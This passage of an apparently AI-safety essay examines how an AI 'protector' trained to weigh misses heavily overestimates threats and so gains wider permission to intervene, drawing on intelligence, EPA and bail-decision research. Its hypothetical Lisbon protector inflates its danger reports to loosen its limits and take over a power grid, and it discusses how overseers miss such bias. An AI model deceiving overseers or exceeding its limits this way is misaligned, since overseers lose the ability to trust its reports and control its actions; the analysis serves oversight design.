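Both could have affected the JIC. Analysts remembered that Iraq had used chemical weapons, and the undocumented destruction of weapons is harder to picture than a hidden bunker. Most JIC assessments begin with a request from a policy department, and a request about Iraq's weapons draws attention to the possibility that it has some. Either explanation could hold even if the analysts were completely honest and missing a threat were no worse than raising a false alarm.

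Fear of blame is harder to classify. It might only lower an analyst's threshold for issuing a warning, without changing the estimate. It might lead an analyst who thinks a threat is 10% likely to report 40%, which would be strategic inflation. Or it might make the analyst dwell on signs of danger until 40% seems right, which would be honest overestimation. Tetlock and Mellers favour the first possibility. They argue that when politicians berate an agency for its latest mistake, the easiest response is to shift the threshold for issuing warnings to avoid repeating it.

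On that account, agencies should warn too readily after a missed attack and too reluctantly after a false alarm such as Iraq. If analysts instead respond to a lasting difference in the consequences of the two errors, they should overestimate threats after both kinds of scandal. Butler and his colleagues had the impression that past underestimates influenced the JIC more than past overestimates did, which fits the second pattern, but they based it on one set of assessments. A proper test would follow an agency's estimates through several scandals of each kind.

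Friedman's paired questions could help to separate the lean towards "true" from a lean towards danger, if researchers applied them to threats and checked the outcomes. Let *a* be the average percentage that officials give to "the threat is real" and *b* the average they give to "the threat is not real". If the lean towards "true" is equally strong for both versions, then

lean towards "true" = (a + b − 100) / 2

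danger estimate without that lean = (a + 100 − b) / 2

For the official with both biases in the table, *a* is 35 and *b* is 75, so the lean towards "true" is 5 points and the remaining danger estimate is 30%. The other 10 points of overestimation are the difference between that 30% and the 20% of such threats that turn out to be real. Researchers would need many threats to measure the 20% reliably. They would also need to ask officials about equally vivid but harmless events, such as a surprise victory in a football tournament. If officials overestimated those by as much, availability would be a better explanation than fear of missing a threat.

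Researchers could use an archive to check whether caveats disappear more often from frightening estimates than from others. The JIC might have dropped caveats just as readily from forecasts of Iraq's harvests. If so, the fault would lie in how people summarize reports, and it would distort threat estimates mainly because threat analysts write down so many worst cases.

None of this would show that unequal costs change beliefs. To test that, researchers could randomly assign analysts to two groups that work on simulated cases for several months. One group would lose 99 points for each missed threat and one for each false alarm, while the other would lose the same amount for either error. Both groups would see the same evidence and learn the same outcomes. Afterwards, the researchers would privately ask everyone for probabilities on new cases and pay them by a proper scoring rule, so that exaggeration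 would cost them money. If the first group's private estimates were higher than the second's, and too high compared with the outcomes, the unequal penalties would have made honest analysts overestimate danger.

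## Why an honest overestimate still widens permitted impact

Intelligence analysts who overestimate a threat usually leave the response to someone else. A minister or a general who reads their report can question it, ask for a second opinion, or do nothing. A protector under the permission rules described at the start has more direct influence, because its own number sets the limit on what it may do. The argument that an honest overestimate widens this limit has three premises and a conclusion:

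1. The more danger the protector reports, the more impact the rule permits.
2. The protector reports more danger than there is.
3. The rule uses only the reported number, so it permits the same impact whatever made that number high.
4. Therefore, the protector has permission to do more than the danger justifies.

None of the premises involves honesty. The Oslo and Lisbon protectors both report a 40% chance of an attack on the power grid when the evidence supports 10%, but only the Lisbon protector is lying. If the rule allows a takeover above 20%, both may take over the grid, although an accurate protector could not. An overseer with a perfect lie detector would stop the Lisbon protector but let the Oslo protector go ahead. The Oslo protector would then probably take over the grid, because it thinks an attack is quite likely.

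Under a threshold rule, an overestimate matters only if it raises the estimate from below the threshold to above it. If the threshold is 5%, a protector that reports 4% instead of 0.1% still can't intervene, and one that reports 92% instead of 10% could have intervened anyway. Under the proportional rule, any overestimate increases the permitted impact by the same factor.

### When overestimating danger means doing more

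Overestimating danger is often the safer mistake when deciding whether to do something risky. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory. Before it started smashing gold nuclei together, some people worried that a collision might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would fuse with ordinary matter, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists calculated upper limits on the risk. Kent advises anyone relying on such a limit alone to ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. If the true risk is far lower, following this advice may delay or prevent a useful experiment, but it won't endanger anyone.

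Drug regulators can make a similar mistake. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far too much about errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, such as keeping a good one off the market. This caution may harm patients who go without a drug, but it leads the agency to permit too little, as the robot's safety critic did when it overestimated the risk of a fall.

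A protector's overestimate has the opposite effect. The physicists were estimating the harm that their own experiment might do, so a higher estimate was a reason to hold back. A protector estimates the threat it would leave in place by not intervening and weighs that against the harm its intervention might do, so a higher threat estimate is a reason to intervene. If training also made the protector exaggerate the harm its interventions do, the two errors might cancel out, but weighted training raises only the threat estimates.

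Telling a protector to be cautious therefore doesn't settle what it should do. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids every option. In practice, people have to decide which risks to count. The designers in the running example did this when they set the penalties for misses and false alarms.

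The same problem can arise in statistics. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied how to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough. An assessor rarely knows enough before road testing to say how probable each possible crash rate is. Zhao and colleagues fill the gap with the most pessimistic assumption that fits what the assessor does know. But the assumption that gives the highest expected rate of fatal crashes may not give the lowest confidence that the rate is below a required limit. When they used the worst case for one of these questions to answer the other, the answer was generally too optimistic. It could never have been too pessimistic, because a question's own worst case gives, by definition, the most pessimistic answer.

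A high threat estimate is likewise cautious only for some decisions. It is the cautious assumption when deciding how many ambulances to keep ready, but when deciding how much damage a protector may do based on its suspicions, the cautious assumption is that the threat probably isn't real.

### Counting the cost ratio twice

Suppose the overseers apply the 1% threshold, which is right for accurate probabilities, to an AI whose training has already multiplied the odds of danger by 99. A case passes if its reported odds are above 1 to 99, so its true odds need only be above 1 to 9,801. A case with a 1 in 9,000 chance of being real gets a reported probability of 1.1%, so the AI may intervene. It behaves as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody chose that ratio.

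At a d′ of 2, the cutoff on the AI's suspicion score falls from 1 to −1.3. The average harmless case scores 0, so the AI now acts on many cases that look less suspicious than the average harmless one. Its interventions rise from 1,655 to 9,038 out of 10,000 cases. It catches essentially all of the 100 real threats, 16 more than before, but its false alarms rise from 1,571 to 8,938. Each extra threat caught brings more than 450 extra false alarms, though the designers thought a miss was only as bad as 99 false alarms.

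The AI's total penalty, by its own scoring, rises from about 3,140 points to about 8,940. It would get 9,900 if it never acted or always acted. Counting the penalty ratio twice therefore wastes most of the benefit of the AI's evidence, even though the evidence is as good as before and the AI still ranks the cases correctly.

Overseers might hope to avoid this by requiring a higher probability of a threat before more drastic steps. The table shows how many interventions different thresholds would permit.

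| Threshold the overseers set | True probability that reaches it after inflation | Interventions with accurate estimates | Interventions with inflated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1,655 | 9,038 |
| 5% | 0.05% | 393 | 6,847 |
| 20% | 0.25% | 73 | 3,852 |
| 50% | 1% | 15 | 1,655 |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of interventions but increases the proportion that are unwarranted. At a 1% threshold, the inflated estimates permit about five times as many interventions as accurate ones would, and at 50% they permit more than a hundred times as many. An overseer who reserves a drastic step for threats that are more likely real than not would expect the AI to use it about 15 times a year, but the inflated estimates would allow it 1,655 times.

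### What the proportional rule allows

Suppose the proportional rule's constant, k, is 0.5, and a cyberattack has a true probability of 1% and would do an expected $10 billion of damage if it happened. The AI should be free to cause up to $50 million of disruption to prevent it. If training has raised the AI's estimate of the probability to 50%, the limit becomes $2.5 billion, which is 50 times the right amount.

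Unequal penalties can also inflate the severity estimate. Under the quantile loss described earlier, the AI would forecast $14.7 billion of damage instead of the mean of $10 billion. With both errors, the limit would be about $3.7 billion, which is 73 times too high. For the attack that the AI understood less well, it would forecast $24 billion of damage. That would raise the limit to about $6 billion, or 120 times too high, so the AI would have more freedom to act because it knew less.

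A proportional rule is meant to permit more impact against greater dangers, but inflated probabilities remove most of the difference. A threat with a true probability of 50% should get 50 times the allowance of an equally severe one at 1%. After weighted training, the AI reports them as 99% and 50%, so the likelier threat gets only about twice as much. If all 10,000 cases in the running example were equally severe, the AI's total allowance for the year would be about 23 times too large, and most of it would be for harmless cases.

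Armstrong and Levinstein thought designers could safely exempt some large effects from an impact penalty, partly because people often have a much clearer idea of the good effect they want than of all the bad effects they want to prevent. An allowance that depends on a threat estimate loses this advantage, because it limits how much the protector may change but lets the protector choose what to change.

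### How caution compounds along a chain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a protector whose own estimates help to justify its interventions. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examines how the EPA estimated the cancer risk from chemicals. To estimate chemical releases from factories, the agency often assumed that the factories ran at full capacity, as British analysts did with Iraq's chemical plants. To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, it assumed that someone spent their entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

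The agency also had to choose how to convert animal results into human risks. It compared doses by body surface area rather than weight, which made the risk look about 13 times as high when the data came from mice. It counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, although most benign tumours never become malignant. If researchers had tested several strains, it used the results from the most sensitive one.

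The exaggerations multiply because the estimate is a product of several factors, even though each choice may look prudent on its own. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk depends on five independent factors and an assessor doubles the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. They also describe a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried two values for each of three factors and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew enough to say which assumptions were best, but under its standard procedure the EPA would have picked the most cautious one at each step.

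The AI in the running example could make the same mistake with a power cut. Suppose it estimates the damage by multiplying the number of homes that would lose power, the number of days without it, and the daily cost per home. Its middle estimates are 200,000 homes, two days and $50, which gives $20 million. To be careful, it instead uses the 95th percentile of each factor. If each is five times the middle estimate, the product is $2.5 billion.

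That product is well above the 95th percentile of the damage, because the three factors are unlikely all to be so bad at once. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed this effect for factors whose logarithms follow bell curves. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value, so the sum of three moves up by 3 × 1.645. But independent errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times that of each logarithm. The sum therefore lies

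3 × 1.645 / √3 = 2.85

standard deviations above its middle value. This is the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the damage exceeds it is about 1 in 460, not 1 in 20, and with five factors it would be about 1 in 8,500. The AAPG Wiki, a reference site for petroleum geologists, gives a similar warning about oil reserves, where three inputs at the 90th percentile give a product at 98.7%.

In the power-cut example, the true 95th percentile is about $325 million. The proportional rule is based on expected damage, which is about $84 million, so the careful estimate of $2.5 billion is 30 times too high. If the AI also reported a 1% chance of the power cut as 50%, its allowance would be nearly 1,500 times too large.

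Caution can also build up across AI systems. Suppose one model flags suspicious DNA orders, a second assesses them, and a separate rule decides whether to act. If each treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and each takes the number it receives as an accurate probability, together they behave as if a miss were 729 times as bad. Engineers could prevent some of this by training the second model on what the customers turned out to be doing, so that it learns how much weight to give the first model's output.

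In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) analysed simple products and five published simulations, and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others. The product stays close to the 95th percentile if nearly all of the uncertainty concerns one factor, or if the factors rise and fall together, as they might if larger power cuts take longer to repair.

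An assessor can be cautious at every step and still not overestimate the danger, because the assessment may leave part of it out. In *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, EPA staff report complaints that the agency underestimates risk by studying chemicals one at a time, even though people take in many together.

### A bound on the risk is not an estimate of it

Busza and colleagues tried to set an upper limit on the risk that the Brookhaven collider would cause a catastrophe. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing some collisions like those planned for the collider. If such collisions readily produced killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. From the Moon's survival, they calculated that the chance of a catastrophe during ten years of experiments was below a limit of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 billion, depending on their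 assumptions.

Kent emphasizes that these are bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival limits how high the risk could be, but all of the evidence is consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory implies. The largest bound is 500,000 times the smallest, although both describe the same experiment. They differ because they depend on assumptions about how closely cosmic-ray collisions resemble those in the collider.

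Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean 60,000 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 50 billion would mean about an eighth of a death. He used these figures to argue for restraint by the experimenters. Suppose instead that a protector had to guard the world against the collider and reported one of the bounds as its estimate. It would follow the proportional rule, with k at 0.5 and harm measured in lives. The collider would be equally dangerous whichever bound the protector used, but the weakest would allow it to cause up to 30,000 deaths to stop the experiment, and the strongest would limit it to about 0.06 expected deaths.

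A protector that made this mistake would have even more freedom to act when it had less evidence. In his earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent notes that the lunar evidence gives no useful bound if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei, such as gold, are dangerous. Without other evidence, the only upper limit on the probability would then be 100%.

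A protector that compares threats by their upper bounds can also target the wrong one. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. The upper bound for B is ten times the risk from A, but B's expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. A protector that used the upper bounds could do ten times as much to remove B as to remove A, and the public might then use A instead.

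People can also mistake a guess for an estimate. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic-bomb project, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put the chance slightly lower. Kent couldn't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up. A threshold of three in a million gives little protection if nobody can tell whether the real risk is above or below it.

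### High stakes belong in the threshold

The permission rules already give a protector wider powers when missing a catastrophe would be terrible, through the low threshold or the severity term. Raising the estimate for the same reason counts those stakes twice.

Nichols and Zeckhauser gave a similar reply to people who wanted high estimates of cancer risk because cancer is an especially bad way to die. They argued that if it is, regulators should give more weight to each cancer death they prevent, not exaggerate the number of deaths. They compared this with choosing between two reading programmes, one of which works better for poor students. A school that cares more about those students' progress should give that progress more weight, without overstating how much the programme teaches them.

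The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, made much the same argument in comments summarized by EPA staff. Repeating a 1991 White House document, it said that the choice of a safety margin belongs to the officials who manage risks and "should not be preempted through biased risk assessments". The argument is sound even though chemical companies benefit from lower risk estimates.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can keep the stakes out of an estimate altogether. Many argue that assessors must choose models and parameter values, and should consider the harm a wrong choice would do. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, rejects this argument and defends value-neutral risk assessment. A reply, *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, maintains that enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. For example, a protector with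 limited time must choose which cases to investigate most thoroughly, and should probably choose those with the highest stakes. But it can spend more time on a case without assuming that the threat is more likely to be real.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) defends building some caution into the assumptions themselves, partly because caution tends to safeguard public health when the science is uncertain. That defence is reasonable for a pollution limit that mainly costs money. It is weaker for a protector whose mistakes could shut down hospitals, because exaggerating the threat may also endanger the public.

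The designers may also decide that 99 to 1 is too low. If they think a miss is 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm, then 9,038 interventions is the right number. But they should choose that ratio deliberately and be ready to defend it. In the running example, they chose 99 to 1, and the larger ratio came from applying it twice.

### Overseers can only discount a bias they know

Perhaps the overseers will learn to discount the protector's warnings. If they know that training multiplied the odds by 99, they can divide the odds by 99 to recover the right probability. A rougher correction may introduce new errors. If an overseer notices that only 1% of the cases marked 50% are real and starts dividing every estimate by 50, a threat with a true probability of 50%, which the protector reports as 99%, falls to 2%. Under the proportional rule, the protector would then get a twenty-fifth of the allowance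 it needs for one of the most serious threats it has found.

Overseers often won't know how large the bias is. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, most policy makers who used cancer estimates knew that the estimates were upper bounds, but far fewer realized how many upward adjustments had gone into them. Some policy makers who recognize the inflation are likely to discount the estimates on their own. Nichols and Zeckhauser worry that these policy makers will then rely more on what seems affordable or politically convenient, making decisions even less consistent.

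Applying the same discount to every estimate also can't correct a ranking of threats that is wrong because some estimates are more inflated than others. Suppose one substance is twice as dangerous as another, but assessors overestimate the first by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 10. The second looks two and a half times as dangerous as the first, and it still does after the overseer divides both figures by the same number.

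The EPA nearly based a decision on such a comparison when it proposed to reduce the lead in petrol. Critics objected that fuel with less lead might contain more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk from data on workers who breathed more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. For lead, it had counted only effects documented at or near current levels of exposure, and its figures for heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

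Nichols and Zeckhauser think this mismatch could have blocked the lead rule, but it didn't, partly because the two risks differed so much in size. Even the cautious method predicted fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations, while the EPA thought removing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Further analysis also suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions overall. The EPA had time for that analysis before it tightened the limit on lead in 1985. If a permission rule takes effect as soon as the protector reports a number, the protector may act before anyone can discount that number.

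### When false alarms stop being cheap

False alarms from inflated estimates usually do little harm if the AI only asks a human to look again, but needless requests still take time away from real threats. If investigators could handle only 1,655 cases a year and took them in order of arrival, they would reach about 18 of the 100 real threats among the AI's 9,038 alarms, compared with 84 if they followed an accurate AI's alarms. They could avoid this loss by starting with the highest estimates, since the inflated numbers still rank the cases correctly.

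Larger interventions are a different matter, and inflated estimates permit larger interventions. Under the proportional rule, a true probability of 1% earns 50 times the right allowance. If the AI uses all of it, and the harm grows in proportion, a false alarm that should have cost one point costs 50. A miss still costs 99. The threshold formula then gives

50 / (50 + 99) = 34%

so the AI should intervene on that scale only if the true probability is above 34%.

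Setting the threshold to 34% wouldn't solve the problem while the estimates are inflated. The AI would intervene in about 2,600 cases a year, only 91 of them real, compared with 32 cases, 17 of them real, if its estimates were accurate. At 50 points each, the false alarms would bring its total penalty to about 127,000 points. If it never intervened, the total would be 9,900.

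## Why the overestimate survives experience

A protector that raises nearly 9,000 false alarms a year may not learn from them, because acting on a forecast can hide whether it was right. If the AI blocks a strange DNA order and no epidemic follows, the records look the same whether it stopped an attack or refused a harmless student. A weather forecaster who predicts too much rain finds out on the dry days, because the forecast doesn't change the weather.

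The accurate AI in the running example catches 84 real threats, misses 16 and raises 1,571 false alarms. Each miss ends in visible harm, so the overseers can identify all 16. The AI's 84 successes and most of its 1,571 false alarms look alike, because in each case it intervened and no harm followed.

Suppose the overseers adjust the AI every year to reduce the errors they can see. Its misses add about 1,600 penalty points a year. Lowering the alarm threshold from 1% to 0.14% cuts that to about 200, which looks to them like a great improvement. False alarms rise from 1,571 to 4,950 and the true total penalty rises from 3,140 points to 5,180, but the overseers can't see most of that increase. If they counted only visible errors, they would give the best rating to a protector that acted on everything.

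Retraining can raise the AI's estimates as well as lower its threshold. If the AI retrains only on its known errors, the 16 misses raise its estimates, and there are hardly any known false alarms to lower them.

The overseers also have to decide how to record the 1,655 interventions. If they count each one as a threat averted, the records will contain 1,671 threats, and the base rate will appear to be 17% instead of 1%. If they count each one as harmless because nothing happened, the AI will make the opposite mistake and learn that the most suspicious cases are safe. If they leave the outcomes blank, the AI will learn nothing new about the cases it acts on.

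Even if an AI records the outcome as unknown whenever it intervenes, experience corrects its underestimates more often than its overestimates. Suppose it thinks that 10% of pneumonia clusters are attacks, when the true figure is 0.1%, and that 0.1% of intrusions into power grids are attacks, when the true figure is 10%. If it intervenes only when the probability of an attack is above 1%, it ignores the intrusions. About ten of the first hundred cause blackouts, so it raises its estimate. But it intervenes in every pneumonia cluster and never finds out that nearly all of them are harmless. An AI that began with as many underestimates as overestimates could therefore end up with mostly overestimates, even if its training had penalized misses and false alarms equally. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold for intervening, and the more overestimates go uncorrected.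 With a threshold of 50%, the AI would leave the pneumonia clusters alone and discover its mistake.

### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this evidence gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Labels are selective when decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes anyone observes. The standard example is bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

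| Decision-maker | If it takes the cautious step | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Jails the defendant, and nobody learns whether he would have come to court | Releases the defendant, and the court learns whether he comes back |
| Lender | Refuses the loan, and nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid | Makes the loan, and learns whether the borrower repays |
| Child-welfare agency | Investigates, and learns whether the child enters foster care | Doesn't investigate, and has no such outcome to record |
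| AI in the running example | Intervenes, and usually can't tell whether the threat was real | Leaves the case alone, and learns whether harm follows |

In the child-welfare example from *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), by contrast, the cautious step, an investigation, produces the evidence. But that evidence, placement in foster care, is itself a decision about the child, so it may partly reflect the suspicion that led to the investigation.

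The lending example comes from D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. As a graduate student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to make small loans. When the model rejected someone a loan officer had approved, he could check whether that person had repaid. When it approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan to check. He points out that the visible errors mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicants. A lender that refuses too many good customers therefore won't find the mistake in its records of unpaid loans.

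Selective labels don't always make people too cautious. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The missing outcomes make overestimates hard to correct, but they don't explain how the overestimates arise.

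### The Baxstrom patients

Testing whether a protector's alarms are false usually requires stopping it from acting on them. The US Supreme Court did this by accident in 1966. Johnnie Baxstrom was imprisoned in New York for assault and later moved to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison service. When his sentence ended in 1961, the state kept him there because psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. The court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection by holding him without a jury trial or a proper review.

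New York then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 ordinary ones, where many staff were afraid of them. No psychiatrist had decided that these patients were now safe, so their behaviour after the move was a rare test of the earlier judgments.

Henry Steadman, a researcher at the state's Department of Mental Hygiene, began a follow-up study in 1970 and worked on it with Joseph Cocozza. He described the results in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*. The researchers obtained hospital records for all 967 patients, then studied 246 in detail: 199 men chosen at random and all 47 women. They also collected arrest and conviction records.

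In about four years, 20% of the patients in the sample had some record of assault. The hospitals released 121 of the 246 for at least part of that time, for an average of 28.5 months each. Police arrested 21 of them, and courts convicted nine. Only 26 of the full 967 went back to a secure hospital. (Steadman's later chapter gives 24.)

These results don't prove that the psychiatrists had overestimated the danger. For every patient with a recorded assault, four had none, but even the accurate AI raises 19 false alarms for every real threat it catches. The psychiatrists might have believed that the risk was 20% and considered that too high, but they left no probabilities to compare with the outcomes. However, these patients had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, and a false alarm that confines someone for 14 years needs a much higher threshold than one that delays a DNA order.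 Steadman also reports that the patients caused much less trouble than most people had expected, which suggests that the estimates were also too high.

The psychiatrists may have been able to tell which patients were more dangerous. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same hospitals, and only 6% of those had a recorded assault in their first four years. But the approved patients were older. The men averaged 58, compared with 48 for the men moved by the ruling, and younger patients were more likely to be violent.

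Cocozza and Steadman's later study, *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, found no sign that psychiatrists could identify dangerous people. It followed men whom courts had found unfit to stand trial for serious crimes. Among those later released, 14% of the men psychiatrists had called dangerous were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 16% of the men they had called not dangerous.

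The Baxstrom figures have other limits. The patients were mostly middle-aged, and some may have been dangerous when they first entered a secure hospital. After four and a half years, half were still in ordinary hospitals, where staff could prevent some violence. Records also omit assaults that nobody noticed or reported, so the true share of violent patients may be above 20%. Steadman warned that the group didn't represent the patients then arriving through the criminal courts. The men in the later study were younger, averaging 30 years old.

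The case is better evidence of how an overestimate can last. A patient locked in Dannemora couldn't show that he would have behaved well elsewhere. Steadman writes that because false positives could seldom be observed, the psychiatrists' poor predictions were partly hidden and their record of overprediction stayed "practically unblemished". But their misses made the news. He quotes an Albany newspaper that questioned whether the people running the state's mental hospitals were qualified, in response to four local cases that included two alleged killings by former patients. No newspaper could have run a similar story about detained patients who would have harmed no one, because nobody knew which patients they were.

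### What people learn by withholding trust

People who distrust strangers have the same difficulty. They find out when they trust someone who cheats them, but usually not when they refuse to trust someone honest. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether this lack of feedback keeps people cynical.

In *The Trust Gap*, Dean describes an experiment in which each of 120 participants had €7.50 and could keep it or hand it to a stranger. Money handed over grew to €30, which the stranger could share or keep. Participants watched short videos of 56 people, decided whether to trust each one, and estimated whether that person would share. Some participants learned what a stranger had chosen only if they had trusted that stranger, while others learned it every time.

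Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did, so they put the danger of betrayal at 48% when it was 20%. Those who received feedback every time came to expect 71% to share, so their estimate of the danger fell to 29%. They also handed over the money about 70% of the time. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* quotes Fetchenhauer and colleagues as saying that the underestimation of others "vanishes" with full feedback, but by these figures about a third of it remained.

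The participants seem to have believed their pessimistic estimates, because paying them for accuracy didn't remove the error. But the experiment doesn't show that one-sided feedback caused the error, because people who received no feedback were also more cynical than those who received full feedback. The participants may have arrived cynical, perhaps because of similar one-sided experience outside the laboratory, or because evolution favoured caution, as error management theory would predict. The experiment does show that people can correct much of the error when they see outcomes that would normally be hidden from them.

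A protector could have even less chance to learn than these participants did. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two earlier experiments in which people said how likely a stranger was to return their money and what odds they would need to accept an equivalent gamble. By their own answers, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did in one experiment and 56% in the other. Dunning and his colleagues think people trust partly because refusing might insult the other person. People who trust out of politeness get evidence they would have missed if they had acted on their own estimates. An AI that always follows its threshold never gets evidence this way.

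### How false alarms come to light

Some interventions do reveal whether the threat was real. If the AI has investigators search a laboratory for a pathogen and they find nothing, that is evidence of a false alarm, and it is stronger the more likely the search was to find a real pathogen. Suppose the AI puts the danger at 50%. If the search would find a real pathogen 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. The search also has to come before any step that destroys the evidence, and the protector has to count an empty result as evidence against the threat. Treating it as proof of good hiding is a mistake that was tempting in the case of Iraq's weapons.

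The cases that the AI leaves alone provide evidence too. If the AI whose weighted training multiplied the odds of danger by 99 acts only when its estimate is above 50%, its estimates for the 8,345 cases it leaves alone sum to about 1,100, but only 16 of those cases are real threats. Anyone who added up the estimates would notice the error within a year. If the threshold is 1%, the AI leaves only 962 cases alone. Its estimates for these sum to about five, but almost always none is a real threat, which is a much weaker warning sign. This check works only if the AI makes a similar error in the cases it acts on. It wouldn't expose the mistake about pneumonia clusters, because the AI never leaves a cluster alone.

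A protector can also allow for its own effect on the data if it has something to compare itself with. Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so both groups see similar defendants, and the difference in their results shows what the extra defendants jailed by the strict judges would have done if released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. The algorithm's ranking suggested that jailing an extra 6.3 percentage points could have achieved the same reduction.

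The same comparison would work for two protectors. Suppose an accurate AI and one with inflated estimates are each randomly assigned 5,000 cases, and both use a 1% threshold. The accurate AI intervenes in about 830 cases and misses eight real threats. The other intervenes in about 4,520 and misses none. The extra 3,690 interventions stopped about eight threats and the rest were false alarms, though nobody can tell which ones. With so few misses, chance could change the result considerably. The overseers would also have to accept the eight misses to run this experiment, whereas New York's judges already differed, so nobody had to arrange one.

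This method has nothing to compare if every decision-maker agrees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' prediction to fill in the missing outcomes wherever they consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would preserve any overestimate they share. Applied to the Baxstrom patients before 1966, it could have recorded all 967 as dangerous.

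Another option is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that the decision-maker left alone. This requires that such cases exist and that the records contain everything that influenced the decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably rely on private information. If a judge jails a defendant who threatened a witness in the corridor and releases another with the same file, the released defendant's behavior is a poor guide to what the jailed one would have done. Without further assumptions, one can then calculate only a range for the missing outcomes.

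For a protector, the range may be too wide to help. D'Amour explains that its width depends on how many cases the current system acted on that the proposed one would leave alone. If the overseers considered replacing the inflated AI with the accurate one, there would be 7,383 such cases, all with unknown outcomes. The change would save 7,383 penalty points if all of them were harmless and add about 731,000 if all were real threats. The true saving is about 5,800 points, but the overseers can't learn that from the inflated AI's records. If they count a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they would probably keep the AI they have, unless they were willing to leave a sample of cases alone and see what happened.

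## How to correct the estimate without ignoring the stakes

Overseers who suspect that a protector reports too much danger need to find out why before fixing it. The Oslo and Lisbon protectors, for example, both report a 40% chance of an attack on the power grid when the evidence supports 10%, but only Lisbon is lying. Suppose that Oslo's error comes from weighted training with a weight of 6. The table shows what each should report if the overseers change one thing at a time.

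| What the overseers do | Oslo's report | Lisbon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Make clear that the report can't widen its permission | 40% | 10% |
| Raise the takeover threshold from 20% to 60% | 40% | Above 60% |
| Retrain it with equal weights | 10% | 40% |

Honest overestimation should change with the cost ratio used in training, so a weight of 99 would raise Oslo's report to 92%. It should also persist when the protector has nothing to gain, whereas strategic inflation should vary with what the protector can gain from the report.

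Real protectors may be harder to tell apart. If Lisbon suspects a test, it may report 40% even when no permission is at stake. If Oslo's error comes from something other than the weights, such as false alarms that nobody discovered, retraining with equal weights won't remove it. An agent whose beliefs drift towards whatever loosens its constraints, as Naiff and Goel describe, would answer a neutral question just as Oslo does. To detect that drift, engineers could train two copies, let high estimates loosen the constraints on only one, and check whether that copy's estimates end up higher.

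### What a test for lying can catch

The MASK benchmark (Ren et al.) compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. It would expose Lisbon but not Oslo, which would answer 40% both times and so would correctly be counted as honest.

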